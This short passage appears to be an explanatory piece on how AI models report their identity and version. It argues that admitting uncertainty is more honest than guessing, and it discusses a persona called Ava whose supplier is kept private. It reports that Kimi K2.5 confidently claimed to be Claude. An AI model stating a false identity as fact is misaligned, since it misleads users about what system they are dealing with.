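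A model that has no reliable information about its version can still be honest by saying so and directing the user to the settings page. This is more honest than a guess that happens to be right. It is hard to get a model to do this, because training can leave it with a wrong name that doesn't look like a guess. Kimi K2.5, for example, said that it was Claude, not that it was unsure who made it. A developer who removes a model's name therefore has to check what the model then says about its identity, in more than one language.

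If the model's name comes from the prompt, the software could look up the current model when someone asks and add its name for that one reply. This wouldn't help with Ava if the shop wants to keep its supplier private. The software could still look up the name but would leave it out, so the honest reply would be that Ava can't say.
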